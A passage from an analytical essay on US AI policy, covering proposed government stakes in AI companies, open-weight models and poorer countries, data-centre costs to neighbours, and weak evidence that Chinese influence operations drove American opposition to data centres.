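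These stakes would be worth less to each person than they sound. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion. Divided equally, that is a one-time gain of about $175 per American. A stake would also give the government a financial interest in the growth of a company whose model releases it may have to limit. A tax on profits would create some of the same conflict of interest, but it would cover every company and would not make the government's gains depend on the share prices of a few.

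Company revenues can be a misleading guide to who benefits from AI. If American AI deters an attack, it protects everyone in the country, including people who own no shares in the companies paid to provide it, such as Palantir, though this benefit is very hard to measure. A cheap chatbot can also be worth far more to a user than the developer earns from it. Competition, including from Chinese open models, does much to keep prices low, and they would probably be higher if one American company had won the race outright.

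### What open models spread, and what they don't

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while only 7% expected it to narrow the gap, 16% expected little difference, and a quarter were unsure. Few respondents probably knew much about AI in poorer countries, but Trump's economists have a similar worry. They point out that private investors put over $470 billion into American AI from 2013 to 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union. Poorer regions have even less capital.

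Open models remove one of the barriers to using AI. A start-up in Lagos or a university in Dhaka can download the same weights as Airbnb, adapt them to Yoruba or Bengali and, under most licences, pay the developer nothing. They benefit whichever country leads the AI race.

Open weights make a model widely available, but much of the spending still goes to the companies that sell or rent out the hardware to run it. Small models work on a laptop, but to run the strongest open ones, a user has to buy expensive chips, mostly Nvidia's, or rent computing power from a cloud company, usually a large American or Chinese one. The United States has 4,011 data centres, nearly eight times as many as any other country, according to the estimate that Denford and colleagues cite.

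For many users in poorer countries, a cheap online service will be more useful than open weights because it requires only a phone, although the supplier can withdraw it. Neither helps people without an internet connection, for whom electricity and mobile networks matter much more than which country has the best model. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that fewer than two in five people in Africa were online in 2024.

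Policies meant to win the race can also keep hardware from countries that are not rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including India and most of Africa. Few African buyers would have come near the limits, but India planned larger purchases. Chip companies objected because they would lose sales, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. In this case the industry's interest in selling more chips matched poorer countries' interest in buying them.

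### Who pays for a data centre

The national case for AI conflicts with the local costs of data centres. Trump calls the centres necessary for beating China, as Fortune (2026) reports, and has also said "it's only fair" for companies to cover their electricity costs.

In Loudoun County, Virginia, nearly 200 data centres take up about 3% of the land and produce 40% of the tax revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Virginia's data centre boom divides residents and industry*. That money can pay for schools or keep homeowners' taxes down. Other places may gain less, because property tax depends on officials valuing the buildings properly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026) notes that critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of undervaluing data centres.

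Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) summarises a defence of data centres by the investor Gavin Baker, who also stresses jobs for electricians, plumbers and welders. These are good jobs, but many end when construction does, and a finished data centre employs far fewer people than a factory. Digital Watch credits the industry with around 74,000 jobs in Virginia. Even if all of them depended on the state's sales tax exemption, the exemption would cost about $21,600 per job per year. The cost per job is higher if some of the data centres would have come without the exemption.

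A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in two main ways. The utility may build new power lines and plants and spread the cost over all its customers. In some regions the grid operator also holds auctions that pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand, and if demand grows faster than supply, the price goes up for everyone.

Companies can avoid some of this by generating their own electricity, but that may shift the burden to people who live nearby. *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes Lindsay Shaw of Sterling, Virginia, who was happy to hear that a data centre, rather than a shopping mall, was being built 100 metres from her front door. She now blames its gas turbines for constant noise and says, "We don't want to be outside anymore."

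Shaw's complaint is about the turbines, which suggests that better equipment or a greater distance from homes would satisfy some opponents. Baker makes a similar concession about water, saying that governments should require new data centres to use cooling systems that recycle it. Such rules raise costs, but if data centres are as valuable to the nation as supporters of the race believe, the nation can afford to make them quieter and compensate the neighbours, even if those supporters say it can't. A large national benefit is a reason to share some of it with the people the data centres harm, rather than leave them worse off.

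### Did China create the opposition?

Opposition to nearby data centres grew quickly. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls by the climate news site Heatmap that found registered voters evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby. By May 2026, 71% were against it and 21% in favour.

Some investors and officials blamed China for opposition to data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that foreign "dark money" paid for some of it. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, accused two Utah organisations of working for the Chinese government against his planned data centre there. House Republicans asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing.

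OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. The operators of the first group, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they used ChatGPT to write short comments and make cartoons about data centres raising household electricity bills, then posted them on X with links to genuine news stories about capacity auctions. The second group's operators criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and told ChatGPT to include Trump in cartoons but leave out Xi Jinping.

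Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on a scale of how far influence operations spread, meaning that it stayed on one platform and did not reach other communities. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in August, of which about 200 had posted about AI and energy in a way that might manipulate the debate.

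OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if the public distrusted people who oppose them, so its finding that the campaign failed is more credible than a finding of success would have been. But the company can best see operators who use its own products, and it acknowledges that Chinese operations often rely on Chinese open-weight models, so it could have missed a larger campaign. Graphika, a social media analysis company, would have had a better chance of seeing one because it had followed the debate across several platforms for a year. Its analyst told WIRED that Americans were leading the conversation online (*China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*). Graphika also found Facebook pages run from Bangladesh that posted AI-generated images against data centres, possibly just to make money. 404 Media saw thousands of likes on many such images, so people seeking advertising revenue seem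 to have reached more Americans than the Chinese operators did.

The claims about funding are weaker still. O'Leary said Alliance for a Better Utah had received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Reporters for Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. The group's staff laughed at the accusation and made a fundraising video about it. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at the other organisation, a political consultancy, said nobody paid it to make content, "let alone any foreign government".

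Masley found somewhat better evidence of influence through a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe left-wing groups in the United States. Some of these groups have helped block data centres in one or two places. That deserves attention, but it can't explain a national swing against data centres that includes Republicans. In a Gallup poll cited in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026), 63% of Republicans opposed data centre construction. Even Rosen (2026), who accuses progressive politicians of playing into China's hands in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, accepts that the campaign seems to have had little effect.

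Local people had many reasons of their own to oppose data centres. Elena Schlossberg, a Virginia activist who calls data centres "a plague", began fighting them about a decade ago, when Facebook wanted to build one next to her property, according to Fortune (2025). O'Leary's project in Utah would have used more electricity in a year than the rest of the state. Five county residents sued, saying nobody had properly consulted them. After the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns, O'Leary agreed to shrink the project, by half according to Rogelberg and by three quarters according to Michigan Public.
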